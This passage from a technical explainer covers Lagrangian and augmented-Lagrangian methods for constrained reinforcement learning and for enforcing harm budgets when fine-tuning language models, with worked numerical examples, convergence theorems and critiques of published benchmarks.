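If the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and slows the multiplier's rise. The successive changes in v add up to its current value, so λ equals the running total plus ωv_t, apart from the starting value and the max. This is the augmented Lagrangian's weight with ρ = ω. For equality constraints, the two methods produce the same sequence of policies. For upper limits, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that both can converge to the same points, the local solutions of the constrained problem.

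The proof requires a single gradient step on the policy between multiplier updates. If the operator instead trains the policy to the maximiser before each update, the multiplier stays fixed during that training, and on a straight edge the agent again goes to one end or the other. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend an explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases. Much of constrained reinforcement learning falls between a single step and full maximisation, because its standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes many gradient steps on each batch of experience.

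*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The form of its update includes the basic rule and PID control as special cases.

### A problem that no fixed weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues argue against fixed penalties using an example with a dented frontier, adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. The problem is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that maximises the reward −cos x while keeping the cost sin x within a limit ε, which lies between 0 and 1. The frontier is R = −√(1 − C²), which is dented along its whole length. The best x within the limit is arcsin ε.

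A fixed weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where the cost is 1 and the limit has no effect. A weight above 1 gives x = 0, which leaves the whole budget unused, and at a weight of exactly 1 the two endpoints tie. The local calculus condition gives a multiplier of ε/√(1 − ε²). For a limit of 0.6, this is 0.75, which gives a cost of 1 when used as a fixed weight.

The paper reports that the augmented Lagrangian method recovered the correct x, to the three digits shown, at all eight limits tested from 0.1 to 0.8. The runs used a PI controller with a proportional gain of 40, which the paper treats as equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian. For stability, the gain must exceed the frontier's curvature, 1/(1 − ε²)^(3/2), which is 1.02 at a limit of 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.8. A gain of 40 is more than enough over that range but would be too small at a limit of about 0.96. An operator who doesn't know the frontier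 would not know in advance how large the gain must be.

*How We Can Make Machine Learning Algorithms Tunable*, the second post by Degrave and Korshunova (2021), compares several methods on a non-convex frontier. Solving for the best multiplier and then training at that fixed value sometimes failed to enforce the limit at all. Updating the multiplier and the model simultaneously made training oscillate, and Degrave and Korshunova warn that a researcher could hide this by choosing when to stop. Adding the damping term from Platt and Barr's 1988 paper made training converge. Reducing the cost first, and pursuing the main objective only while the limit holds, also worked, but each step then accounts for only one of the two goals.

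In the cosine example, randomising between the two ends would do better still. At a limit of 0.6, it earns −0.4 on average, while the augmented Lagrangian's solution earns −0.8.

Ramirez and colleagues' other evidence is about how much effort tuning takes. Their sparsity search took seven runs. The two starting points, penalties of 0.001 and 1, left 84.5% and 25.3% of the network's weights in use. Five bisection steps then left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%. The last result is 49.5% sparsity, just short of the required minimum of 50%. Ramirez and colleagues also say that pruning too much hurts performance, but training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% at every penalty.

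A single run with a moving multiplier took 5.2% longer than a fixed-penalty run on a small classification task (5.68 seconds against 5.40) and 1.6% longer on the sparsity task (8.30 minutes against 8.17). Both differences are about the size of the variation between runs. The overhead may be larger in reinforcement learning. Stooke and colleagues, for example, train a separate network to predict future cost.

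Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that fixed penalties suit soft preferences, fit into existing training code, and often give acceptable results with moderate tuning. They also acknowledge that constrained methods can have delicate dynamics and extra settings to tune, and that a model that meets its limit on training data may break it on new data. They argue that a genuine requirement should still be stated as a constraint, and that these difficulties call for better constrained methods.

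### Making the final policy converge

On a straight edge, the policies seen in training are correct on average, but the last one may be far over budget. "Last-iterate" theorems give guarantees for the last policy itself. One way to get such a guarantee is to break ties by adding a bonus for randomness, equal to τ times the entropy of the agent's action choices. The cost of the maximising policy then changes smoothly with λ.

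Suppose A, B and C from the three-policy example are three actions in a single state. With the entropy bonus, the agent chooses each with probability proportional to exp((R − λC)/τ), where R and C are that action's reward and cost. At τ = 0.5 and λ = 1.02, it chooses A 56% of the time, B 6% and C 37%. Its expected cost is 4, which equals the budget, and its expected reward is 3.94, while the optimal reward is 4. The difference of 0.06 is the bias, which comes from sometimes choosing B.

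Halving τ to 0.25 raises the reward to 3.99, but the policy becomes more sensitive to the multiplier. An error of 0.01 in λ changes the expected cost by about 0.95, up from 0.45. An operator who wants less bias therefore has to find the multiplier more precisely, which takes more training.

Theorems often add a second form of regularisation that shrinks the multiplier slightly at each update:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(C − d))

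Subtracting μλ from the multiplier's gradient also damps the cycle, but leaves a small violation. When λ stops changing at a positive value, C − d = μλ, so the policy stays over budget by that amount. With μ = 0.1 and a multiplier near 1, the excess is about 0.1.

Lu and colleagues combine the two forms of regularisation. For a target error of ε in both reward and cost, they set τ and μ proportional to ε. The number of policy-gradient evaluations then grows as 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of policy steps per multiplier update. The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, and it approaches 2 as training moves towards full dual descent. The guarantee requires a good starting policy, which takes some extra training at the first multiplier. It covers only the policy produced by a final round of training at the last multiplier.

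The comparison with earlier work includes two theorems by Ding and colleagues and one by Moskovitz and colleagues, all from 2023. Two of the three theorems use optimistic updates, which can damp the cycle without an entropy bonus.

| Method | Policy-gradient evaluations for error ε | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | One constraint; any state may be the starting state; non-standard projection of the policy |
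| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | ln(1/ε) | One constraint; any state may be the starting state; constants may be unbounded |
| Moskovitz and colleagues, optimistic | No rate given | Works with occupancy measures |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | Any state may be the starting state |
| Lu and colleagues, regularised, K = 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | Strict feasibility; good starting policy |

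An operator can't work out how long to train from the logarithmic rate because its constants are unbounded, even though the rate looks far better than the others. The requirement that any state may be the starting state is also hard to meet for a robot that always starts from its dock. The regularised method of Lu and colleagues avoids this requirement, but its main theorems assume finitely many states and actions and exact evaluation of each policy.

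The theorems for simple parametrised policies leave an additional approximation error. In log-linear policies, action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, which may be unable to represent what the algorithm needs. Guaranteeing an error of ε requires this approximation error to be at most of order ε⁴ for the regularised method, ε⁸ for Ding and colleagues' method and ε¹⁶ for the augmented Lagrangian. At ε = 0.1, these limits are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ before constants, although the papers don't all measure the error in the same way.

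None of these results covers the identical gates. The tabular theorems assume the agent can use any stationary policy, so they cover straight edges but not dents. The theorems don't cover neural networks either, but the augmented Lagrangian paper reports that its method did about as well as established baselines on simulated robots controlled by networks.

### What benchmarks have found

Later comparisons have been less favourable to PID control than Stooke and colleagues' own experiments. *Saute RL* tuned it extensively and found no significant difference from the basic rule. On one driving task, both methods had a task score of 2.91. PID control had a lower average cost than the basic rule (13.7 versus 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 versus 64).

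Spoor and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 2,480 training runs on four navigation and four locomotion tasks. They first trained PPO with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 to trace each task's frontier. They then compared the best fixed weight, the basic rule and a PI controller at two cost limits per task, using ten runs of 35 million steps per combination. The table gives counts across the 16 pairs of task and limit.

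| Method | Highest return among methods within the limit | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weight | 2 | 7 |
| Basic rule | 7 | 4 |
| PI controller | 6 | 7 |

No method met the limit in the remaining case. The basic rule never exceeded the limit by more than 11%, but the PI controller's worst result was an average cost of 27.5 against a limit of 10.

This is weak evidence against PI control, because the study used a single pair of gains, both 0.0001. The basic rule's step size was 0.035, 350 times the controller's integral gain. A run has 1,750 batches, so with one update per batch, a steady constraint violation of 10 would raise the PI multiplier by less than 2 over the whole run. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that other gains need testing.

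Measuring a frontier by sweeping fixed weights can't reveal its non-concave stretches, because exact maximisers always trace a concave curve. On the Hopper task, the measured curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. The second steep stretch must therefore come from imperfect training, noise or smoothing.

Individual runs also varied widely. On HalfCheetah, with a fixed weight and a cost limit of 400, the average cost was 284 and the standard deviation across runs was 428. A method that meets the limit on average can still produce a policy that breaks it, and Spoor and colleagues ask whether operators should train with a stricter limit than they need.

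*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering several kinds of robot, found Lagrangian methods the most effective on safety overall. They did better than methods based on constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep every update within the limit, but they struggled to earn reward on robot arms.

The gains are harder to choose when there are several constraints. *LOCU* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested PID control on a task with multiple constraints, using gains similar to those of Stooke and colleagues. Only a narrow range, around K_I = 0.001, kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits. The wide range of workable gains that Stooke and colleagues found with one constraint may therefore not carry over to several.

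## Enforcing a safety budget on a language model

Developers who want a chatbot to be helpful without being harmful usually start from a reference model that already follows instructions. They use human comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harm. They then fine-tune the chatbot to raise its helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score within a budget. An extra term in the objective penalises the chatbot for moving away from the reference model. This term keeps the chatbot's responses close to the kind that the two models can score reliably, and it also removes the ties that make a correct multiplier hard to use elsewhere.

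### The problem and its closed form

Let x be a prompt and y a complete response. If we treat the whole response as a single action, each episode has one step and the problem is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β E_x[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))], subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

The KL divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved from the reference model π_ref:

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

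It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the penalty, in units of reward, for a given departure.

Suppose first that π can be any distribution over responses. Expected reward and cost are linear in the response probabilities, and the KL divergence is strictly convex in them, so the problem is concave. The duality gap is then zero if some π keeps the expected cost strictly below the budget. Because there is only one step, the response probabilities serve as the occupancy measures.

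For a fixed λ, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, find the Lagrangian maximiser by rewriting the Lagrangian as a single KL divergence. Define

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

where the normalising constant Z_λ(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

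r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z_λ

Substituting this into the Lagrangian turns its value for one prompt into

−β KL(π ‖ π_λ) + β log Z_λ(x) + λd

Only the first term depends on π, and it is highest, at zero, when π = π_λ. The dual function is therefore

g(λ) = β E_x[log Z_λ(x)] + λd

π_λ is the only policy that maximises the Lagrangian. If two different distributions both maximised it, their average would have the average of their rewards and costs but a KL penalty below the average of theirs, so its Lagrangian value would be higher. π_λ is also stochastic, and at the best multiplier it is the constrained optimum, so the operator doesn't need to mix policies.

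The slope of g is the unspent budget, as before. The curvature of g is the variance of the cost under π_λ for each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Expected cost therefore falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to this curvature. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the curvature for any number of constraints.

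### One prompt and two responses

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses. The safe one has reward 0 and cost 0, and the risky one has reward 1 and cost 1. The reference model gives each half the time, β is 0.1 and the budget is 0.3. The formula gives the risky response a probability of

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/β))

With λ = 0, the model is almost always risky. To get p = 0.3, we need λ = 1 + 0.1 ln(0.7/0.3), or about 1.085. At this λ, the dual function is 0.292, which equals the expected reward of 0.3 minus a KL penalty of 0.008, so the duality gap is zero.

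If the operator sets λ too low by 0.1, the expected cost rises to about 0.54. The table shows how this depends on β.

| β | Best λ | Expected cost if λ is 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.847 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.085 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 1.008 | 0.9999 |

The cost depends on λ only through (λ − 1)/β, so cutting β by a factor of ten makes the same error in λ change this ratio ten times as much. As β approaches zero, the tie at λ = 1 returns.

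Expected cost is less sensitive to λ when the prompts are varied, because each prompt switches responses at its own λ. If the reward of the risky response is spread evenly between 0 and 2 across prompts, the expected cost is about 1 − λ/2 even with β close to zero. The best multiplier is then 1.4, and lowering it by 0.1 raises the expected cost only from 0.3 to 0.35. The single-prompt example is a worst case, but it is fairly accurate for prompts that resemble each other.

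### Safe RLHF and constrained DPO

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied this constrained problem to language models in a method called Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). The method trains the model with PPO on the combined score r − λc and adjusts λ during training. Huang and colleagues object that taking a few policy steps per update of λ gives an inaccurate slope for the dual function, which is the usual weakness of updating the policy and λ simultaneously.

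Liu and colleagues replaced PPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses with an ordinary classification loss. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss solves the KL-regularised reward problem. In each round of dual descent, their method relabels the pairs according to r − λc and runs DPO on them. They compared the result with Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained, at a cost limit of 0.

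| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost | Spread of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO without a constraint | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Beaver-v1 stayed 11.64 units under the safety budget, which suggests that its multiplier was too high for this limit. The models are not fully comparable, because Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B and the others from Llama 2. Safe RLHF also did well in a later comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, described below.

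Liu and colleagues state that strong duality holds for a model π_θ with network weights θ. Their proof differentiates the objective twice with respect to each response probability and gets −β/π(y|x), which is negative, so the objective is concave in the probabilities. It does not show concavity in the weights, and it doesn't show that the distributions a network can produce form a convex set. The proof therefore covers the class of all response distributions and says nothing about a restricted one. (Their strict-feasibility condition, as printed, also lets the cost lie slightly above the limit, which must be a sign error.)

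A restricted policy class can have a duality gap even with the KL term. In the example with two identical gates, the agent must pass each gate with the same probability p and is rewarded for passing both. If the reference model uses p = 1/2, with β = 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, the best regularised reward is 0.08 but the dual value is 0.21. The gap is 0.13, compared with 0.21 without the KL term. The penalty makes the dent in the frontier shallower, but removing it requires a larger β.

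### Computing the multiplier before training

The closed form allows a shortcut. The dual function contains only the reference model's responses and their scores, so an operator can minimise it without training anything. Huang and colleagues do this in two stages:

1. Sample responses from the reference model, score them, estimate Z_λ(x) for each prompt as an average over its samples, and minimise the estimated g(λ).
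2. Fine-tune the model once, with the reward r − λc at the λ just found.

The same scored responses can be reused for any budget and any β, which takes much less compute than retraining the model at every λ, as Liu and colleagues do. Huang and colleagues also point out that the multiplier update in constrained DPO can let λ become negative, so it may solve a different problem when the budget is loose.

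They tested the shortcut on Alpaca-7B with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. They set eight safety targets, ranging from 1.4 points below the reference model's score to 5.4 points above it, and compared the improvement predicted by the dual calculation with the fine-tuned model's actual improvement. The predictions were close, and the models nearly met their targets. A second version replaces the scoring networks with two models, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety, and infers the scores from their response probabilities. It did slightly worse because those models were imperfect.

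The number of responses per prompt matters more than the number of prompts. The estimated multiplier was stable from about 600 prompts, but it came out too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict targets. The two-response example suggests why. With two samples per prompt, a quarter of prompts yield two risky samples, and no reweighting can make those safe. The multiplier has to rise to 1.22 to bring the estimated cost down to 0.3. The true expected cost is then only 0.1, so the error makes the model safer than the target requires.

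### How far a network falls short of the ideal

Stage 1 of the shortcut finds the best multiplier for all response distributions, and stage 2 then trains a network that may not be able to produce the ideal one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, bound the damage. They assume a parametrisation gap ν: for any response distribution there is a setting of the network whose probabilities differ from it by at most ν in total, and whose KL divergence from the reference model differs by at most ν, on every prompt. Let M be the largest absolute value of the reward or of any constraint violation, and ‖λ‖₁ the sum of the multipliers. If the network can meet its budgets with enough room to spare, then

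duality gap ≤ (M + β + M‖λ‖₁) ν

Here λ is the best multiplier vector for the unrestricted problem with each budget tightened by Mν. The argument is the same as for ε-universal networks. The powers of 1/(1 − γ) disappear because a whole response counts as one action, and the extra βν term accounts for the change in the KL penalty.

A small gap is a statement about values, and the operator deploys a policy. For the policy that the network reaches at the unrestricted best multiplier λ*, as in one-shot training, Zhang and colleagues bound the error in expected cost by

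√( 2L (M + β + M‖λ*‖₁) ν )

where L is the highest curvature of the dual function. The error in regularised reward is of the same order, √ν.

The square root comes from the shape of the Lagrangian near its maximum. A policy's shortfall from that maximum is exactly β KL(π ‖ π_λ), and a small KL divergence allows a much larger difference in probabilities. In the two-response example, a policy with a shortfall of 0.001 at the best multiplier can give the risky response 36.5% of the time instead of 30%, which is 22% over budget.

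The difference is even larger on the scale of real scores. Suppose M = 30, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, and the variance of the cost for any given prompt is at most 25, so that L = 250. With ν = 0.001, the duality gap is at most 0.06, but the bound allows the expected cost to miss its target by 5.5 points, so a nearly optimal dual value guarantees little about the budget.

Zhang and colleagues also propose an iterated method, which is dual descent on the network itself. It aims at the best multiplier for the network, which may differ from λ*. A network's dual function can have kinks, so ties can come back, but the bound covers every tied maximiser and thus limits how far apart they can be. It has the form

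2 √( (L + L²/μ)(M + β + M‖λ‖₁) ν )

where λ is now the network's best multiplier and μ is the curvature of the unrestricted dual function at λ*. Since μ is at most L, this is at least twice the one-shot bound when the multipliers are equal. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the iterated method.

### Is a uniformly small ν plausible?

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that large transformers can approximate any function of the relevant kind and that practitioners keep aligned models close to the reference model. The first argument applies to some sufficiently large network. The second concerns the policies reached during training, while the assumption covers every policy and every prompt.

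Read literally, the assumption fails for the models in the experiments. Consider policies that give one fixed, arbitrary 100-token response to each prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, specifying each response takes about 1,500 bits. A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, enough to specify responses to about 75 million prompts, but there are about a billion prompts of just two tokens. The network therefore has fewer settings than there are such policies. No setting can be within a distance of 1 of two different policies, so for some policies ν is at least 1, which makes the bound useless.

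The KL condition is also hard to meet. If the reference model gives a response a probability of e^−1000, which is not extreme for a long string of nonsense, then moving 0.1% of the policy's total probability away from that response changes the KL divergence by about 1.

A weaker assumption would be enough for most of the argument. The proof of the duality gap requires the network to approximate only one policy, the best one for the tightened budgets, and the comparison of dual functions requires only the policies π_λ. These policies are all reweightings of the reference model by two scores that networks of similar size compute. The errors are also averaged over prompts. A 7-billion-parameter model can quite plausibly represent this family well on ordinary prompts. But per-token errors add up, so an error of 0.001 per token allows an error of up to 0.5 over a 500-token response. Nobody has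 measured ν even for this narrower family, so the theorem shows how errors would scale but does not certify any particular model.

### One-shot and iterated training compared

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They required the mean safety score, which is the cost with its sign reversed, to exceed the reference model's by at least 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 points. The iterated method started from the one-shot multiplier. In each round, it generated 64 responses to each of 600 prompts to measure the cost, then ran one epoch of DPO. It used the same total number of epochs as one-shot training.

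One-shot training tended to fall short of the low thresholds and overshoot the high ones, while the iterated method stayed closer to all seven. Its responses were also more helpful at the same level of safety. At a threshold of 5, it produced more responses with safety scores near 20 and fewer below −20.

The theorems assume that training maximises the Lagrangian exactly, so they can't explain the iterated method's advantage. A simpler explanation is that the iterated method measures the trained network's behaviour and corrects the multiplier accordingly. The one-shot multiplier is right only if the network ends up at π_λ, and a few epochs of DPO may not take it there.

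The other experiment had two constraints. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA2-7B model to be more helpful while raising its harmlessness and humour scores by set amounts, in 14 combinations. The improvements generally came close to the required ones. These are some of the changes in helpfulness:

| Required rise in harmlessness | Required rise in humour | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
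| 0.20 | 0.20 | +1.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | +0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 |

From the second row to the third, humour rises by 0.9 and helpfulness falls by 0.15, or about 0.17 per unit of humour. From the second to the fourth, harmlessness rises by 0.6, humour rises by 0.3, and helpfulness falls by 0.71. Harmlessness clearly reduces helpfulness more than humour does, by over 1 point per unit if humour's effect per unit stays the same.

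In both experiments, the scoring networks that guided training also produced the results above, so these results test whether the method controls a score. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models and more complex constraints to future work.

### Methods from 2026

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, return to updating the policy and multiplier simultaneously, which needs neither a closed form nor repeated retraining. Their method predicts the next policy and multiplier before each update. If the policy can be any response distribution, the last policy converges to the constrained optimum at a geometric rate. If the policy is a network, it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the error of each update.

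Their toy problem is nearly the same as the two-response example, with a reference probability of 0.3 for the risky response, a budget of 0.3 and β = 0.05. With step sizes of 0.6 for both policy and multiplier, the standard method fails to converge and the optimistic one converges. A linear approximation near the optimum shows that the step size causes the failure. If the standard method computes both updates from the old values, deviations from the optimum grow when the multiplier's step size exceeds β/(0.3 × 0.7), about 0.24, and shrink when it is smaller. The KL term damps these deviations, but only in proportion to β.

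In the experiment on Alpaca-7B, Li and colleagues used PPO for the policy and applied the optimistic correction to the logarithm of the multiplier. The corrected run met the safety constraint with a higher reward than the standard one. They chose aggressive step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the result shows that the correction tolerates bad settings, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned baseline.

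*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method finds λ by binary search on a small set of prompts. For each user prompt, it then samples several responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure called best-of-N. On Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, responses exceeded the budget when the multiplier was smaller than the calculated one and were needlessly less helpful when it was larger.

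Best-of-N always picks the top-scoring response, which is not the same as sampling from π_λ, although the paper treats it as an exact match for the theory. In the two-response example at λ = 1.085, best-of-8 returns the risky response only when all eight samples are risky, which happens 0.4% of the time, although the budget allows 30%. With λ just below 1, it returns the risky response 99.6% of the time, so the jump that the KL term had removed is back. The calculated multiplier probably worked in the experiments because the prompts were varied and switch from risky to safe responses at different multipliers. Drawing one of the N samples with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β) would follow the theory more closely.

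Safe RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harm, whether scoring networks or GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. Among inference-time methods, Best-of-N with the calculated λ did best. Methods that steer the model token by token did worse. For them λ is only a heuristic, because the exact rule requires averaging over every possible continuation.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* examines how errors in the learned scores affect whether a policy meets the budget. If the learned cost score is off by at most ε for every response, a policy that meets the budget under the learned score can exceed it under the true score by at most ε. The operator can therefore guarantee the original budget under the true score by lowering the budget for the learned score by ε, provided some policy can still meet the lower budget.

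A useful ε is hard to find. The paper assumes that the true scores are linear in known features of the text, and its basic error bound grows exponentially with the size of the fitted coefficients. In its experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, which maximises safety subject to a helpfulness requirement, the coefficient vector has a length of about 116. At that length the bound reaches its ceiling of 232, far above the required helpfulness improvement of 0.24. The policy met the requirement on held-out prompts, with a shortfall of 0.0000, but only according to the learned score.

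### An average over prompts

The budget limits the average cost over prompts and responses, so low costs on harmless questions offset high costs on dangerous ones. In the table from Liu and colleagues, constrained DPO with λ = 0.4 meets the limit of 0 with a mean cost of −0.58, but the standard deviation is 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed, 49% of responses would be above the limit. For Beaver-v1, the figure would be about 13%.

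The optimum can also concentrate harm on a few prompts. Suppose 99% of prompts are like the two-response example, and on the other 1% the risky response is detailed, dangerous advice with a reward of 25 and a cost of 20. With the same reference model, β and budget of 0.3, the best multiplier is about 1.22. The model then gives the risky response to 10% of ordinary prompts and 99.8% of dangerous ones. The optimisation is working correctly, because dangerous advice earns 1.25 points of reward per unit of cost and the multiplier subtracts only 1.22.

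The guarantee also depends on the mix of prompts. If dangerous prompts rise to 2% after deployment, the average cost rises from 0.3 to 0.5 even though the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many resampled sets of prompts and using one of the higher values. This protects against an unlucky sample of prompts, but not against a change in what users ask after deployment.

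A separate budget for dangerous prompts would help if the operator can recognise them. Raising the multiplier for those prompts from 1.22 to just 1.27 holds their average cost to 0.3 as well, and reduces the share of dangerous advice from 99.8% to 1.5%. A small error in a prompt's multiplier matters more when the stakes on that prompt are larger.

### The price of a score

The multiplier is the number of points on a learned reward score that offsets one point on a learned cost score. Human comparisons only show which of two responses to the same prompt is worse, so adding 10 to the cost of every response to one prompt would leave all the comparisons unchanged but could push the model over an absolute budget. Safe RLHF addresses this by also training the cost model on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, which puts the boundary at zero. Huang and colleagues, and later Zhang and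 colleagues, set the budget relative to the reference model's cost score, which cancels any such shift. The budget then requires an improvement over the reference model, so how safe the result is depends on how safe the reference model was.

A harmful response that the cost model overlooks is a more serious problem. Suppose the two-response example has a third response that is as harmful as the risky one and has the same reward of 1, but a learned cost of 0. The reference model gives it 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. At β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000. The best multiplier falls to 0.47, and the model gives the overlooked response 70% of the time, the risky one 30% and the safe one 0.2%. The measured cost is exactly 0.3, but 99.8% of responses are harmful. The low multiplier also makes safety seem to require giving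 up less reward than it does. With β = 1, the overlooked response would appear only about 4% of the time. A strong KL penalty therefore gives some protection, but it makes the model less helpful.

Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the scores cause only proportionally small violations of the budget. But they measure those errors on the reference model's responses, so a mistake on a response that model rarely gives hardly counts. The constant of proportionality must therefore depend on how much more often the trained model gives such responses than the reference model does.

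An independent judge can reveal differences between a response's safety score and its actual harm. When Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate best-of-N responses, changing λ made little difference to its ratings of either helpfulness or harmlessness. They attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring networks. They recommend relying on the networks to check the constraint. They may be right, but the same result would appear if changing λ mostly affected features that the networks reward and other readers don't notice. Human ratings of the same responses would help distinguish these explanations.

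## Telling a duality gap from other shortfalls

When a run exceeds its budget or earns too little reward, the cause may be a duality gap, but it may also be a badly chosen learning rate, a tie between policies or a few unlucky test episodes. To distinguish these causes, the operator can train at a range of fixed multipliers and see where the budget falls among the results.

### The sweep

1. Train one policy to minimise cost and another to maximise reward. If the first is still over budget after thorough training, the budget is probably out of reach at any multiplier. If the second is within budget, the agent needs no penalty.
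2. Take the two measured points nearest the budget, one on each side, and set λ to the slope of the chord between them. Train several runs at this λ from different random seeds.
3. Freeze each trained policy, measure its cost and reward on fresh episodes, and plot every run with error bars.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until runs at the chord's slope no longer land above the chord. Then draw the concave envelope over the points and read its height at the budget.

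Non-inferior set estimation, a method from 1979, takes the next weight from a chord. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben, 2023) extends it to three or more objectives. The method usually needs fewer runs than a grid because, as *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) points out, evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced points on the frontier. For example, on a simulated drone task with a cost limit of 20, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports rewards of 0.90, 0.87, 0.75, 0.49 and 0.40 for five fixed multipliers. Another run between the third and fourth would be more informative than one between the first two. Grids also take a lot of computation. The one that Spoor and colleagues trained took about 5,750 core-hours for each task.

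Plotting individual runs matters because their average may not correspond to any policy. If half the runs at some λ end at a low cost and half at a high one, the average lies on the chord between the two. Spoor and colleagues found a wide spread of costs on HalfCheetah, about what ten runs would give if three had a cost of 950 and seven had a cost of zero. We can't tell from the published averages whether that happened.

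The multiplier also has to apply a constant weight to the cost gradient. Spoor and colleagues rescale that gradient at every update so that, at λ = 1, it has the same length as the reward gradient. Their λ is therefore not in units of reward per unit of cost and can't be compared with the slope of the frontier. With exact gradients, the two terms could cancel only at λ = 1, so the rescaling could itself produce a jump in cost there. Noise and averaging soften this effect, but an operator who wants to read the frontier's slope from λ should turn the rescaling off.

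### An invented sweep with a jump

The numbers in this example are invented. The budget is 25, and cost and reward each have a standard error of 1. The last column is the height of each supporting line at the budget, R − λ(C − 25).

| λ | Cost | Reward | Line height at the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 104 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 66 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 35 | 51.5 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 65 | 51.5 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 69 | 58.5 |
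| 0.25 | 56 | 73 | 65.3 |

The cost jumps from 10 to 40 as λ falls from 1.1 to 0.9, and the budget lies between these two costs. The chord joining the two points has slope 1 and height 50 at the budget, with a standard error of about 1. If training is exact, the dual value is at least 50, the height of the chord, and at most 51.5, the height of the lowest supporting line. If further runs at λ = 1 all end near one end of the chord or the other, the supporting line at λ = 1 also has height 50 at the budget, and the two bounds meet.

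The plot of the sweep looks the same whether the chord lies along a flat edge or over a dent. On a flat edge, policies with costs between 10 and 40 exist and tie with the two ends at λ = 1, but training may not return them. Over a dent, no weighted sum selects the policies in between, which *ParetoChat* (2026) calls unsupported.

An earlier proposal used neighbouring multipliers to bound the error over a dent, but *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* warns that this can be very inaccurate. Here the neighbouring multipliers show only that the best single policy within budget earns between 35 and 50.

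### Flat edge or dent?

To find policies below the chord, the operator has to train directly for budgets inside the jump, using an augmented Lagrangian with a strong enough quadratic penalty. The next table shows two possible outcomes, again with invented numbers. The chord's height at cost C is 25 + C.

| Budget | Flat edge: cost, reward | Distance from chord | Dent: cost, reward | Distance from chord |
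|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.2, 39.6 | −0.6 | 14.9, 36.2 | −3.7 |
| 25 | 24.7, 49.5 | −0.2 | 25.0, 41.0 | −9.0 |
| 35 | 35.1, 59.8 | −0.3 | 34.8, 52.5 | −7.3 |

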